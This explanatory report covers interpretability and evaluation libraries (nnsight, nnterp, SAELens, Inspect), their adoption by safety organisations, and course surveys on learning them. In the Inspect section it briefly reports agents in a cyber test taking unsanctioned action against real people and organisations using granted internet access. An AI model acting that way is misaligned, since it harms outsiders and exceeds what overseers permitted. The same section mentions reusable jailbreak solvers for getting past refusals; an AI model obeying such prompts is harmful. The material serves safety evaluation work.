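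The same paper surveys 184 interpretability papers. Of those published since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that scored below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge on which guessing gives 25%. Much more capable open-weight models existed by then, and Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suggest that engineering barriers may be part of the reason they weren't used more. The survey can't separate this from other reasons for choosing small models, which are also cheaper and usually easier to understand.

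Newcomers to nnsight still need to know how each model family names its parts and what each part returns. They also need to keep up with changes in the library and in Hugging Face's code. In the April 2026 guide for AI agents, the class for loading a language model is `LanguageModel`, and GPT-2's layers return tuples. By November, the introductory example used `TransformersModel`, and the layers returned plain activations.

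### Common names for nnsight

nnterp, which Dumas wrote as a thin layer on top of nnsight, removes most of the naming problem. It keeps a set of renaming rules for each architecture. For GPT-2, `transformer.h` becomes `layers` and `attn` becomes `self_attn`, while Llama's names need hardly any change because nnterp's scheme is close to Llama's own. It also provides `layers_output[6]`, which gives the activation itself whether or not the layer returns a tuple.

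```python
from nnterp import StandardizedTransformer

model = StandardizedTransformer("gpt2")

with model.trace("The Colosseum is in the city of"):
    source = model.layers_output[6][:, -6].save()

with model.trace("The Eiffel Tower is in the city of"):
    model.layers_output[6][:, -6] = source
    logits = model.logits.save()
```

With the model's name changed, the same code runs on Llama. The tools now refer to the output of layer 6 as follows:

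| Tool | On GPT-2 | On Llama |
|---|---|---|
| PyTorch hook, attached to | `model.transformer.h[6]` | `model.model.layers[6]` |
| nnsight | `model.transformer.h[6].output` | `model.model.layers[6].output` |
| nnterp | `model.layers_output[6]` | `model.layers_output[6]` |
| TransformerLens 3 | `blocks.6.hook_out` | `blocks.6.hook_out` |

Dumas designed nnterp to combine TransformerLens's uniform names with nnsight's use of the original models. At the time, TransformerLens used its own copy of each model, and nnsight had no uniform names. TransformerLens 3.0 has since adopted much the same solution, so it and nnterp now differ mainly in how users write interventions. Someone who knows one should find the other familiar.

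nnterp has ready-made functions for some common experiments as well. nnterp's *A unified interface for mechanistic interpretability of transformers* includes an example that patches an activation from a prompt about England into one about France with a single call. The user still specifies the prompts, the layer and the position.

The introduction to nnterp lists knowledge of nnsight as a requirement, so newcomers still have to learn it, and the rule about the order of layers still applies. According to nnterp's *NNsight Best Practices*, nnsight's own cache stores activations under the original names, so the differences between models can reappear there. Access to attention weights is less reliable than nnterp's other features because it depends on the names of variables inside Hugging Face's code. If Hugging Face renames one of them, access to attention weights may stop working until somebody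 updates nnterp.

### SAELens

The tools described so far give researchers access to activations. SAELens helps them interpret what they find, by splitting an activation into features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). A standard SAE encodes an activation x as features f and decodes them into x̂ like this:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W_enc and W_dec and the offsets b_enc and b_dec. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. Each feature i has its own column dᵢ in the matrix W_dec, and when the feature is active, the SAE adds fᵢdᵢ to the reconstruction. A common form of the training loss is

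‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ‖dᵢ‖

This is the earlier loss with each feature weighted by the length of its column. Without the weighting or some similar constraint, training could reduce the penalty by halving every feature and doubling every column, without changing the reconstruction or the number of active features. Some newer SAEs drop the penalty and keep only a fixed number of the largest features.

Training an SAE requires activations from a large amount of text, so loading one that somebody else has trained saves a great deal of work. An SAE suits only the model and layer it was trained on, so the landmark example has to move to another model here. The introductory example for SAELens loads an SAE for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small open-weight model from Google. This SAE turns the 2,304 numbers that the model holds for each token into about 16,000 features. Suppose `source` and `target` are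 Gemma's activations after layer 12 at the landmark's name in the Colosseum and Eiffel Tower prompts, respectively.

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(
    sae_id="layer_12/width_16k/canonical",
    release="gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical",
)
f_source = sae.encode(source)
f_target = sae.encode(target)
patched = target + sae.decode(f_source) - sae.decode(f_target)
```

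The last line replaces the Eiffel Tower's features with the Colosseum's and keeps the part of the original activation that the SAE did not reconstruct. The researcher then pastes `patched` into the Eiffel Tower run with any of the methods above. The researcher can also swap a single feature i by adding (fᵢ of the source − fᵢ of the target)dᵢ to the target activation. If that alone changed "Paris" to "Rome", the researcher would have narrowed the cause from a whole activation to one feature out of 16,000.

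The SAEs are ordinary PyTorch modules, so they accept activations from a hand-written hook, nnsight or TransformerLens, although SAELens is most closely integrated with TransformerLens. Users have to match the SAE to the right model, layer and weight processing. For an SAE trained on centred activations, uncentred ones are the wrong input even though they have the right dimensions.

Finding the relevant feature is a separate task. In *Murano*, Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) looked for a feature for California in a version of Gemma 2 2B. They ran six sentences containing the word through an SAE and ranked eight candidate features by how active they were on that word. SAELens can do the encoding, but someone has to choose good sentences and check that the top feature stands for California rather than, say, American states in general.

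### What the researcher still has to decide

However short the code, the researcher chooses the prompts, the layers, the positions and a way to measure the effect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* presents patching as a procedure to repeat over all activations of interest. The scores after a patch typically lie between those of the two unpatched runs, so it isn't enough to look at the most likely word. A common measure starts from the difference D between the model's scores for "Rome" and "Paris":

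share of the effect = (D patched − D Eiffel) / (D Colosseum − D Eiffel)

Suppose D is −4 in the Eiffel Tower run, 3 in the Colosseum run and −0.5 after the patch. The patch has produced half of the full change, but the model still answers "Paris". A newcomer who printed only the answer, as the code above does, would conclude that the patch had no effect.

Even correct code can give results that are hard to interpret. Bayat Makou and colleagues used Murano, their own library built on nnsight and nnterp, to repeat a well-known study of GPT-2 Small. In a typical sentence from that study, Mary and John go to a store, John gives someone a drink, and the model has to name the recipient. When the group patched the attention heads one at a time, the three with the strongest role in producing "Mary" were the same as in the original study. But when the group replaced the output of all three with its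 average, the model's preference for the right name hardly changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. The experiment therefore didn't show that the model needs those heads, and someone who had run only the patching could easily have overstated the finding.

Few studies measure how much effort the libraries save. *NNsight and NDIF* compares code for one edit to three numbers inside a Llama model, which takes six lines with PyTorch hooks and three with nnsight. Bayat Makou and colleagues count 10 statements for one experiment in Murano and 14 in nnsight. They add that such counts don't measure usability, and they didn't time any users.

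In the earlier break-even example with a twelve-week deadline, recruiting is worthwhile only if a library cuts about two and a half weeks from the ramp-up. Writing ten fewer lines of code won't save a good programmer that much time on a single small model. A library could save that much for a team that studies many architectures or would otherwise have to set up a model like Llama 3.1 405B itself.

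A researcher who switches from TransformerLens to nnsight has to learn new names and a new way of writing interventions, but already knows why to count tokens from the end and which two runs to compare. Bayat Makou and colleagues point out that teams combining libraries may also have to match one library's names for model components to another's and convert results between formats.

AI coding agents can take over much of this translation, and the libraries' developers are preparing for them. nnsight comes with instructions that users can install in two of these agents, Claude Code and OpenAI Codex. Larson is working on a tool that uses Claude, Anthropic's model, to draft the adapter for a new architecture. A newcomer whose agent writes the code doesn't need to memorise commands, but still has to notice when the code patches the wrong token, reads the wrong one of two similar activations or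 uses weights that don't suit the analysis.

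## Inspect: how it works and what organisations that adopted it report

Testing how a model behaves takes a good deal of supporting code, though it needs no hooks into the model's internals. A program has to send each question to the model, retry failed requests, grade the answers and keep a record. If the model acts on a computer, the program also has to supply one that the model can safely break. Inspect does these jobs, and several organisations have replaced their own software with it. Their accounts are among the few first-hand reports of what a shared tool does for a working team.

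### From a question to a score

Each Inspect eval is a task, which combines a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) teaches this in its *Tutorial* with a short quiz on computer security. The adapted version below has a single question.

```python
from inspect_ai.solver import generate, system_message
from inspect_ai.scorer import model_graded_fact
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
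from inspect_ai import Task, task

questions = [
    Sample(
        input="How should a login system store passwords?",
        target="hashed with a salt, using e.g. Argon2 or bcrypt",
    ),
]

@task
def password_advice():
    return Task(
        dataset=questions,
        solver=[system_message("Answer in a few words."), generate()],
        scorer=model_graded_fact(),
    )
```

Hashing turns a password into a scrambled value that is hard to reverse, so a thief who copies the database doesn't get the passwords themselves. A salt is random data that the system mixes into each password first, so that two users with the same password get different values.

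When the task runs, Inspect puts the question into a state, an object that holds the conversation so far. Each step of the solver changes the state and passes it on. Here `system_message` adds the instruction to be brief, and `generate` sends the conversation to the model and adds its reply. The scorer, `model_graded_fact`, then uses a grader model to check whether the reply in the finished state contains the target fact. If the reply is "Argon2 with a unique salt", the grader should mark it correct.

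After the last question, Inspect reports the accuracy and its standard error, a measure of how much the accuracy could vary by chance. Suppose a longer quiz has 50 questions and the model gets 40 right:

standard error = √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.057

A second model with an accuracy of 0.74 got only three fewer questions right, which is too small a gap to rank the two with any confidence.

Unless the user names another model, the tested model grades its own answers, so comparing two models would also compare two graders. A grader can also be too literal. One that looks for the word "salt" may mark a reply of just "bcrypt" wrong, even though the advice is sound because bcrypt adds a salt by itself. Newcomers find such cases by reading the answers, and they need to know some computer security to recognise them.

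For multiple-choice tests, Inspect has a built-in solver that writes the lettered options into the prompt and a matching scorer that checks the letter chosen. Algebra is harder to grade because 2x + 3 and 3 + 2x are the same answer, so the tutorial builds a scorer that asks a model whether two expressions are equivalent. More than 200 ready-made evals are available, so users often don't need to write their own for well-known benchmarks.

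### Running the test on another model

The user names the model when starting the test:

```
inspect eval passwords.py --model openai/gpt-6-luna \
    --model-role grader=google/gemini-2.5-pro
```

Replacing `openai/gpt-6-luna` with `anthropic/claude-sonnet-4-6` runs the same test on one of Anthropic's models, and a name that begins with `hf/` loads an open-weight model from Hugging Face. Companies use different formats for messages, tools and settings, so Inspect has a plug-in for each provider, which UK AISI explains converts Inspect's format into the provider's. Inspect has built-in support for over 20 providers. TransformerLens's adapters do a similar job, but they handle differences in models' internals rather than in companies' interfaces.

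For one quiz and one model, a programmer could replace Inspect with a short loop, which an AI coding agent could write in minutes. Inspect saves more work as the number of runs grows. A single command can run every test in a set on every model in a list and retry failed requests. Running the same command again resumes interrupted work where it stopped.

Researchers can also reuse one another's solvers. *Inspect AI, An OSS Python Library For LLM Evals* (Husain, 2025), a set of notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, JJ Allaire, describes an internal AISI package of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. Each jailbreak is a solver, so a researcher can import it and insert it before the `generate` step of an existing test. A newcomer can try a colleague's jailbreak on new questions without understanding how it works, which is close to what Parnas wanted from modules.

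A newcomer with questions can also ask an AI assistant instead of a colleague. The UK AI Security Institute publishes Inspect's full documentation, about 185,000 tokens, as a file for this purpose. A plug-in helps coding agents monitor running evals and read their logs.

### When the model has to act

A model that gives good advice about passwords may still write bad code. To test this, the researcher gives it a file with a weak password function and asks it to repair the function.

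```python
from inspect_ai.util import sandbox
from inspect_ai.tool import bash
from inspect_ai.scorer import (
    CORRECT, INCORRECT, Score, accuracy, scorer, stderr,
)
from inspect_ai.dataset import Sample
from inspect_ai.agent import react
from inspect_ai import Task, task

WEAK = """
import hashlib
def hash_password(p):
    return hashlib.md5(p.encode()).hexdigest()
"""
CHECK = "from store import hash_password as h; assert h('a') != h('a')"

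@scorer(metrics=[accuracy(), stderr()])
def uses_salt():
    async def score(state, target):
        result = await sandbox().exec(["python3", "-c", CHECK])
        return Score(value=CORRECT if result.success else INCORRECT)
    return score

@task
def password_repair():
    return Task(
        dataset=[Sample(
            input="Make hash_password in store.py secure.",
            files={"store.py": WEAK},
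        )],
        solver=react(tools=[bash()]),
        scorer=uses_salt(),
        sandbox="docker",
        message_limit=30,
    )
```

The task still has a dataset, a solver and a scorer, but the sample now includes a file. The solver is an agent, a model that uses tools in a loop, and its only tool runs commands in a Linux shell. The scorer tests the repaired function rather than the model's written answer. It hashes the same password twice and checks that the two values differ, as they do when the function uses a random salt. The original function fails this check, and a salted one passes.

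Inspect first uses Docker, a free program, to start an isolated environment called a container, and copies `store.py` into it. Then it sends the model the request and a description of the shell tool. The model might call the tool to print the file. Inspect runs that command in the container and sends back the text, the model calls the tool again to overwrite the file, and this cycle repeats. UK AISI's *ReAct Agent* explains that the loop ends when the model calls a special `submit` tool. If the model stops using tools without submitting, it gets a message to continue or submit, because models sometimes announce an action and then don't take it. Here the limit of 30 messages stops a model that never finishes. Afterwards the scorer runs its check and Inspect deletes the container.

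Few newcomers could write this code well in their first week, and it would be much the same in every organisation. But Inspect runs whatever check its user writes, and this one is weak. A function that returned random text would pass, although a login system that used it could never recognise a returning user. A better scorer would also confirm that the right password still works and a wrong one doesn't.

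Settings can change a result just as much. By default the agent may submit once, but a researcher can allow three attempts, with Inspect prompting the model to try again after a wrong answer. If a model succeeds on 40% of attempts and the attempts are independent, allowing three raises its success rate to 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. Two teams could therefore report 40% and 78% for the same model on the same task. Someone who has learned Inspect in one team knows where to look for the setting that caused the difference.

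### Isolation by default

Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends the model's commands into it. According to UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, each sample gets its own sandbox, so one attempt can't interfere with another. If the user supplies no configuration, Inspect also cuts the container off from the network, so the model in the password test can't download bcrypt. It can use scrypt, a similar algorithm that comes with Python, or the researcher can install bcrypt in the container beforehand.

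A newcomer can easily give the container internet access by accident. Inspect's default configuration turns off the network, but a newcomer's own configuration file replaces it completely, even if the file was written only to give the container more memory. Docker allows internet connections by default, so the new file also has to include the line that turns off the network. That line affects only what runs inside the container. The Python code of a custom tool runs outside, with Inspect, and can reach the internet regardless of the container's settings. The `local` sandbox type provides no isolation, and Allaire advises using it only when the whole evaluation already runs inside another sandbox.

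Some tests need stronger isolation than Docker provides. UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit* classifies isolation along three axes: which tools the model may use, how well the sandbox protects its host machine, and what the model can reach over a network. A test may be strict on one axis and loose on another. For high-risk tests, the toolkit includes a plug-in for virtual machines, which are harder to break out of than containers because each runs its own operating system. Ready-made evals can specify their own isolation settings. For example, UK AISI's *Cybench*, a set of hacking challenges, runs by default on Kubernetes, a system for managing containers across many machines, "for security reasons".

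UK AISI's *Incident Report* says that in July 2026, agents in 10 of 122 runs of an AISI cyber test took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations, using internet access that AISI had deliberately given them. If experienced testers can misjudge that risk, newcomers need tools that keep the network closed until someone has a reason to open it, which AISI now requires. *Safe AI Evaluation* (Lu, 2026) recommends a second boundary around the sandbox that would hold even when testers relax the controls inside.

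### Logs and the viewer

Each run produces a log in a standard format. According to Husain's notes, the log records the model and the solver's steps, every sample with its input, output and score, the number of tokens used, and any errors. The log viewer opens in a browser or in the code editor VS Code. For an agent, it shows the full sequence of messages, commands and results.

In the password test, a researcher could open a passing run to see whether the model wrote a proper salted hash or returned random text. In a failing run, they could see whether it wrote bad code, refused the task or got stuck because the container lacked a program. All three count as failures in the accuracy figure, but only bad code reflects the model's skill at writing secure code. For large numbers of runs, a companion package, Inspect Scout, has a model read each transcript and answer a question, such as whether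 the tested model refused.

Inspect's logs may save mentors more time than the shorter code does. A newcomer can turn a set of results into a website with one command and send a colleague the link, and the colleague can read exactly what the model did without repeating the run. People who move to another team that uses Inspect already know how to read that team's results.

### The infrastructure around Inspect

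Inspect can run on a laptop, but a large study needs much more. If a team tests five models on 200 agent tasks, three times each, it has 3,000 runs to complete. With Docker, Inspect by default runs two sandboxes per processor at once, so a computer with 16 processors would run 32 at a time. If each run took 20 minutes, the study would take about 31 hours, provided the computer could handle the load. The team also needs somewhere to store the results, a way to control spending and a secure place for the passwords that give access to commercial models.

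In UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, the institute describes this supporting work as rarely documented and "developed from scratch by every team that attempts serious evaluation". It released the playbook, a guide to its own methods and systems, on 18 June 2026. The guide has five layers:

| Layer | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Evaluate | Writing repeatable tests that work with agents and allow comparison between providers |
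| Isolate | Containing the tested model, with stronger barriers for riskier work |
| Connect | Passing requests to model providers while keeping records and controlling costs |
| Run | The researcher's machine, data and computing power, and a way to deploy applications |
| Scale | Running the largest open-weight models on hardware of supercomputer scale |

Inspect is the tool for the first layer, and the sandbox plug-ins belong to the second. The playbook links to open-source code for the other layers only where such code exists. A team that follows it still has to build or buy some of the parts and find people to run them. UK AISI's job advertisement *Software Engineer* describes a Core Technology team made up of several smaller teams, which build Inspect, run evaluations at scale and host open-weight models for other researchers.

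When an organisation expands suddenly, a library may shorten each newcomer's ramp-up, but missing infrastructure delays everyone at once. If ten newcomers join an organisation that needs six weeks to set up a secure place to run agents, and they can do nothing useful until then, it loses 60 person-weeks. That is more than the 50 person-weeks the library gained in the earlier example by cutting four weeks from each ramp-up. The newcomers would not really be idle the whole time, but the comparison suggests that an organisation expecting a surge should set up its infrastructure first.

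AISI doesn't estimate how much time the playbook saves. The best evidence that its first layer is useful comes from organisations that replaced their own working software with it.

### Apollo Research's three-month trial

Apollo Research, which tests frontier AI agents for safety, had built a lightweight framework for its own evals and run tens of thousands of samples with it. In 2024 it tried Inspect for three months, then stopped using its own framework for new work. Apollo Research's *Apollo is adopting Inspect* gives four arguments for switching and four against.

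Apollo argued for a common framework because it thought organisations were duplicating effort on shared problems, such as secure sandboxes, and could solve them better together. It said a common framework would also make evals easier to share. In earlier collaborations, it had found it "quite painful" to rewrite its evals for the frameworks its partners knew. Apollo speculated that developers in different teams might also find it easier to share expertise, since they could compare code and would use the same concepts. It also believed in open-source tools and wanted to help build them.

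But Apollo would have less control over the design. Its own framework prioritised type safety, which catches errors such as passing text to a function that takes numbers, and Inspect didn't. A general library would also be more complex than one built for Apollo, and new features might take longer to arrive because outsiders would decide when to add them. Moving existing evals to Inspect could take weeks and introduce new bugs.

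The trial eased the worry about slow responses. Inspect's developers often answered complex questions within minutes or hours, and many features that Apollo requested were ready the next morning. New users might not get such attention in a crisis. Allaire reported in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that about 50 people had contributed to Inspect by late 2024. By June 2026 more than 240 had, and a rush of newcomers would add many more people with questions.

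Apollo also expected Inspect to add features that would have taken Apollo months to build itself, such as secure sandboxes and tools for interpretability-based evals. When UK AISI quoted this in 2026, it presented the features as a reason for the switch and left out that Apollo was making a forecast. The estimate of months is also for experienced engineers building infrastructure, so it doesn't show how long a newcomer takes to learn.

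Apollo's strongest argument is its complaint about rewriting evals, because it had already done that work. That complaint is about moving code between organisations, though. Apollo's argument about expertise is closest to the hope that people's skills will carry over, but Apollo called that argument speculation. It did not say how much time it spent migrating or hoped to save. According to UK AISI, Apollo was still building all its new evals on Inspect in June 2026, so it seems not to have regretted the switch.

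### METR's cloud platform

METR, an independent organisation that measures what AI agents can do, also had its own open-source evals platform, Vivaria. Its job listing *DevOps Engineer* once advertised for an engineer to run it. METR has since built a new platform on top of Inspect. Mischa Spiegelmock, a METR engineer, called Inspect "absolutely central" to METR's evaluations.

According to METR's *Hawk*, a researcher using the new platform lists the tasks, agents and models in a configuration file. Hawk then starts isolated containers on a cloud service, manages the credentials for commercial models, collects the logs and loads the results into a database. Researchers browse the results in a web interface. Hawk thus provides much of what a large study needs beyond Inspect, including parts of what the playbook calls Isolate, Connect and Run.

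METR publishes Hawk for others to use, but most of the effort falls on whoever sets it up for an organisation. According to METR's setup guide, that person needs an account with Amazon's cloud service, a domain name and several programs, and the installation builds about 12 container images. A person who joins an organisation where Hawk is already running only has to install a small command-line program.

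METR runs copies of Inspect with small changes, which it describes as "lightly-patched". A researcher who knows the public version should have little trouble with them. But if even METR, which is closely involved in Inspect's development, keeps its own variant, other adopters probably have local differences for a newcomer to learn too.

### Governments and AI companies

Outside the UK, the best-documented government user is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In August 2025, UK AISI reported that it had helped CAISI, METR and Apollo adopt its sandbox plug-ins for their own agent evaluations. UK AISI says other government institutions, which it doesn't name, have also adopted Inspect and the sandboxing tools. In 2024, Allaire said that other countries' AI safety institutes were among Inspect's contributors.

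Governments may gain more from a shared framework than private organisations do. CAISI and AISI test models from the same few companies, and if their tests run on the same software, one institute can repeat the other's work or lend it a specialist. But the public statements show only that the institutes use common tools, not whether anyone has moved from one to the other or how long they took to settle in.

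There is less evidence about AI companies. In notes on a talk by Inspect's creator, Husain reports that Inspect has become the preferred framework at many of the largest AI labs, "including Anthropic, DeepMind, and Grok". "Grok" may mean xAI, which has a model of that name, or Groq, a chip company whose benchmarking tool OpenBench is listed among Inspect's extensions.

Published software gives firmer evidence. In an earlier 2026 list of Inspect extensions, UK AISI credits Anthropic with Petri, a framework that automatically generates scenarios to test hypotheses about a model's alignment. Some of Anthropic's staff must therefore know Inspect well, but the company's main internal tests may not run on it, and a recruit who knew Inspect might still have to learn the company's private systems.

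UK AISI's *Inspect Extensions*, from June 2026, lists more than two dozen add-ons, whose makers include METR, Hugging Face, Redwood Research and the Vector Institute in Canada. Katz and Shapiro described this kind of indirect benefit, and Apollo had counted on it, choosing Inspect partly because it expected others to choose it too. However, about half of the add-ons come from AISI and Meridian Labs, the two organisations that develop Inspect, so outside investment in the library is smaller than the length of the list suggests.

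### Time to productivity

None of these organisations appears to have published how quickly new hires who already knew Inspect became productive, or how equally able hires who didn't know it compared. Their reports show that teams with working software judged Inspect worth switching to and believe it saves them time. The reports are probably too favourable, because organisations that try a framework and reject it have little reason to say so, and much of the testimony appears in AISI's own publications.

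A few individual users have commented on Inspect. Soon after the library's release in 2024, a self-described newcomer wrote in *AI Safety Institute’s Inspect hello world example for AI evals* that it "seems easy to use" and removes repetitive code, but admitted to not knowing what experienced researchers would want from such a tool. This is one person's first impression from an introductory example, which is far from a result that a team could build on.

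A more experienced programmer, a maintainer of the shared library SAELens, was less confident about learning Inspect quickly. The maintainer's funding request on Manifund, *1 month full time contributing software to Inspect*, listed not learning the codebase fast enough among the reasons the project might fail. The plan was to improve Inspect itself, which requires far more knowledge of its code than writing an eval does.

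An employer could measure the benefit with records it already has. It would take the time from each hire's first day to the first eval whose results the team used, and compare people who knew Inspect on arrival with people who didn't. The difficulty is numbers. Suppose that ramp-up times have a standard deviation of four weeks and that knowing Inspect saves two weeks. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, each group would need about

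n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 4² / 2² ≈ 63 people

Few safety organisations hire enough evaluation researchers in a year to test whether knowing Inspect helps new hires start faster, so several would have to pool their records. They would also need to compare hires who know Inspect with hires who learned the same work on a different framework, because people who know Inspect have usually run evals before and would be likely to start faster with any framework.

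## Surveys from training programmes

Employers haven't published how quickly their recruits learn the shared libraries, but courses that teach the libraries survey their students. The fullest results come from ARENA, a five-week, full-time course in London for people who want to do technical work in AI safety. Its interpretability week teaches TransformerLens and sparse autoencoders, and its evaluations week teaches Inspect. Students spend the remaining weeks on the basics of neural networks, reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results) and a final project.

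### Confidence before and after

ARENA asks participants to rate their own skills out of 10 before the first day and again on the last. ARENA 8.0 ran from 25 May to 26 June 2026, and 26 people completed it. Their average confidence in identifying circuits (the parts of a model that together carry out a particular task) rose from 4.3 to 7.9, and their average confidence in evaluations rose from 3.7 to 7.3. The 29 participants in ARENA 7.0, in January and February 2026, reported a bigger gain on circuits, from 4.2 to 8.7.

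ARENA concluded from the 7.0 ratings that its interpretability week turns beginners into "competent practitioners" who can contribute to research. The ratings can't support that conclusion because they only measure confidence. Someone who has just found a known circuit with a teacher in the room may feel sure they could do it again and still make no progress on a model that nobody has studied.

The starting ratings are unreliable too. Some participants in ARENA 6.0, in autumn 2025, said the course had made them realise how little they knew at the start. If they had overrated themselves at first, they learned more than the survey suggests. ARENA has since asked participants at the end of the course how accurate their first ratings were. In 7.0, about equal numbers said too high, too low and about right. In 8.0, most said about right, a sizeable minority thought they had underrated themselves,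 and two thought they had overrated themselves. There is no obvious way to correct for errors that go in both directions.

Confidence also rose in skills that don't depend on the four libraries. In 8.0, participants' confidence in building a DQN agent, a standard reinforcement learning exercise, rose from 3.3 to 7.9, a larger gain than the one on circuits, though from a lower start. A week of good teaching seems to add three or four points in almost any subject, so the gain on circuits can't be attributed to TransformerLens.

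### Estimates of self-study time

ARENA also asks participants how long they would have needed to learn the same material equally well by themselves. The table gives the average answers in weeks. ARENA spends one week on each subject.

| Subject | ARENA 6.0 | ARENA 7.0 | ARENA 8.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network basics | 2.5 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interpretability | 3.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 3.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
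| Evaluations | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Total | 10.8 | 9.4 | 9.6 |

Participants in ARENA 8.0 estimated that studying alone would have taken them a total of 9.6 weeks. ARENA compares this with the five weeks of the course, but four weeks is a fairer comparison because the fifth is for projects. Either way, participants thought the course was about twice as fast.

Participants compared a course with self-study, and they would presumably have used TransformerLens and Inspect in both, so their answers don't measure the time that the libraries save. To estimate that, ARENA would have to ask how long the same material would take without the libraries, and few participants could answer, because they have never tried.

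The estimates are more useful as a rough guide to how much a volunteer could learn before an emergency. The estimate is 1.3 weeks of self-study for evaluations and 2.4 weeks for interpretability, which includes learning how transformers work. Both are shorter than the four weeks of tool learning in the earlier twelve-week ramp-up example. However, they are guesses by people who had just enjoyed a course and had not studied alone. Several participants in 8.0 also said that they or others had got through only about half of the interpretability material.

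The interpretability estimate has fallen by about a third since ARENA 6.0. Better AI tutors could be one reason, but the participants also changed. ARENA 8.0 had the most academically senior group so far, with twelve of the 26 participants holding or pursuing doctorates.

The low figure for evaluations is good news for Inspect if it means that people can learn the basics without a teacher. ARENA sees it less favourably, as a sign that participants could have learned much of the week's material on their own. Only one of the 26 chose that week as their favourite, while nine chose interpretability.

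The comments ARENA published are mostly about the teaching and exercises rather than the libraries. In the evaluations week, participants often wanted quicker feedback on whether their work was on track. Some asked what separates a strong eval from a weak one, and how to think about baselines and statistical significance. Working with AI coding agents was among the topics participants most often asked ARENA to add.

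### Structure, motivation and teachers

One participant in ARENA 8.0 said the programme helped their learning mainly by providing "the structure and motivation for it to actually happen", rather than by making it faster. ARENA's exercises and the libraries are free online, but people who could start right away often don't, or they stop partway.

In 2025, TARA, a part-time course in Australia, taught most of ARENA's material, but not reinforcement learning, on 14 Saturdays in Sydney and Melbourne. Of its 21 participants, 19 finished, which meant attending at least ten sessions and completing a project. Those 19 put their chance of finishing ARENA's curriculum alone at 41.8% on average, and nine of them put it at 30% or lower. TARA also took a deposit of 150 Australian dollars from each participant and paid back 165 to those who finished, so some of their motivation was financial.

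In an emergency, volunteers might be highly motivated, but they would still lack structure unless somebody chose the exercises, set the pace and answered questions. Publishing tutorials is probably not enough, so a plan that relies on volunteers learning TransformerLens beforehand should include a course.

Courses need teachers, but not necessarily senior researchers. TARA's first course had one remote teaching assistant for all 21 participants. TARA's *One week left* (2026) advertises a teaching job of about 13 hours a week for someone who has strong machine-learning skills and has completed most or all of ARENA's curriculum. With a class of 21, such a teacher could give each participant about 37 minutes a week, roughly 6% of the eleven or so hours a week that participants in the first course spent on it. This is far below the quarter of an expert's time assumed in the break-even example.

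Teaching a fixed set of exercises is easier than supervising research because the teacher already knows the answers. Even so, ARENA's participants relied heavily on its teaching assistants, whom they could call over through a chat channel, and several called the teaching one of the best things about the course. ARENA is considering extra help on the hardest days.

### Jobs and selection

At the end of ARENA 8.0, six participants had full-time jobs in AI safety due to start within four months, all offered before the course began. Six others were in hiring processes, two of which had come about through the course. After 7.0, four participants were in hiring processes, one of them thanks to the course, and nearly everyone else was applying or planning to. ARENA collected these answers on the last day, too early to learn how anyone performed at work.

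The people who take the course are also far from typical. ARENA 8.0 drew about 570 applications and chose among them with a coding test and interviews. Eight of the 26 who finished had already worked or done research in AI safety. ARENA says it is not a true entry-level programme. TARA was less selective, with 46 applicants for 21 places and no interviews, so its completion rate may be a better guide to how a broader group of recruits would do.

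Because courses select strong applicants, it is hard to tell how much they contribute to their graduates' success. *A Proposal for a Better ARENA* was written by someone who took the course, later taught on it and then became a research manager at MATS. It argues that the course works mainly as a signal, because an employer who sees ARENA on a CV learns that the applicant passed a difficult selection process. That would be informative even if the course had taught the applicant nothing. The writer points to ARBOx, a two-week version of the course in Oxford. At least four of its graduates went on to elite fellowships, but the writer suspects they had a very good chance of getting in without it.

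James Lester, who has worked on ARBOx's admissions and evaluation, thinks this is at most part of the explanation. Participants rated ARBOx's help with their technical skills 9.15 out of 10 on average, much higher than its value as a signal. But participants may not know why an employer picked them, and Lester warns that answers given at the end of a course can mislead. When he wrote, ARBOx was following up with participants after six months.

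James Hindmarch, who leads ARENA, says in a reply to the proposal that an unpublished analysis of applicants near the cut-off found that attending affected what they did next. Such applicants are nearly equal in ability, so those who did not attend are close to a comparison group, and this is much better evidence than a before-and-after survey. Hindmarch adds that signalling could explain the effect. Both groups could also download the same libraries, so even a clean result would measure the effect of the course rather than of the libraries.

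The proposal's main complaint applies to any use of course results to measure readiness. ARENA's exercises are small, have one right answer and come with tests that check the code, but a researcher has to design the experiment, set up the computers and decide whether a surprising result is a discovery or a bug. Hindmarch replies that a course made up only of research projects would struggle to find applicants, because few people would manage to learn the basics by themselves beforehand.

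### Volunteers who build real evals

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, has trained newcomers by giving them work that others will use. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes five-week cohorts of volunteers, in which one technical project manager oversees five to ten engineers. Each volunteer takes an eval from a published paper and rebuilds it in Inspect.

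The first week is for onboarding. The volunteer then writes a plan covering the eval's scope, its scoring and how to check that it works. The project manager and another volunteer review the plan before any coding starts. Volunteers submit draft code for review and test one another's evals on part of the data. The finished eval's results should be within 5% of the published result. Volunteers often have to investigate larger gaps, because many papers leave out settings such as the exact model configuration.

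An accepted eval is a useful result because other researchers can run it, which makes this design more informative than a confidence rating, at least in principle. Abbas and colleagues conclude that the cohorts bring in more contributions while maintaining quality. However, they don't report how many volunteers started, how many finished or how long each eval took. *Inspect Evals*, a funding request from Arcadia Impact, which ran the cohorts, doesn't report these figures either.

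The request does include some individual cases. Matt Fisher, a software engineer with 20 years of experience, joined as a volunteer in July 2024 and was the project's main contracted engineer by January 2025. Michael Schmatz of UK AISI wrote that the collection's many examples make it easier to write new evals, especially for people new to Inspect. Arcadia Impact had asked users for statements to support its request, so criticism was unlikely.

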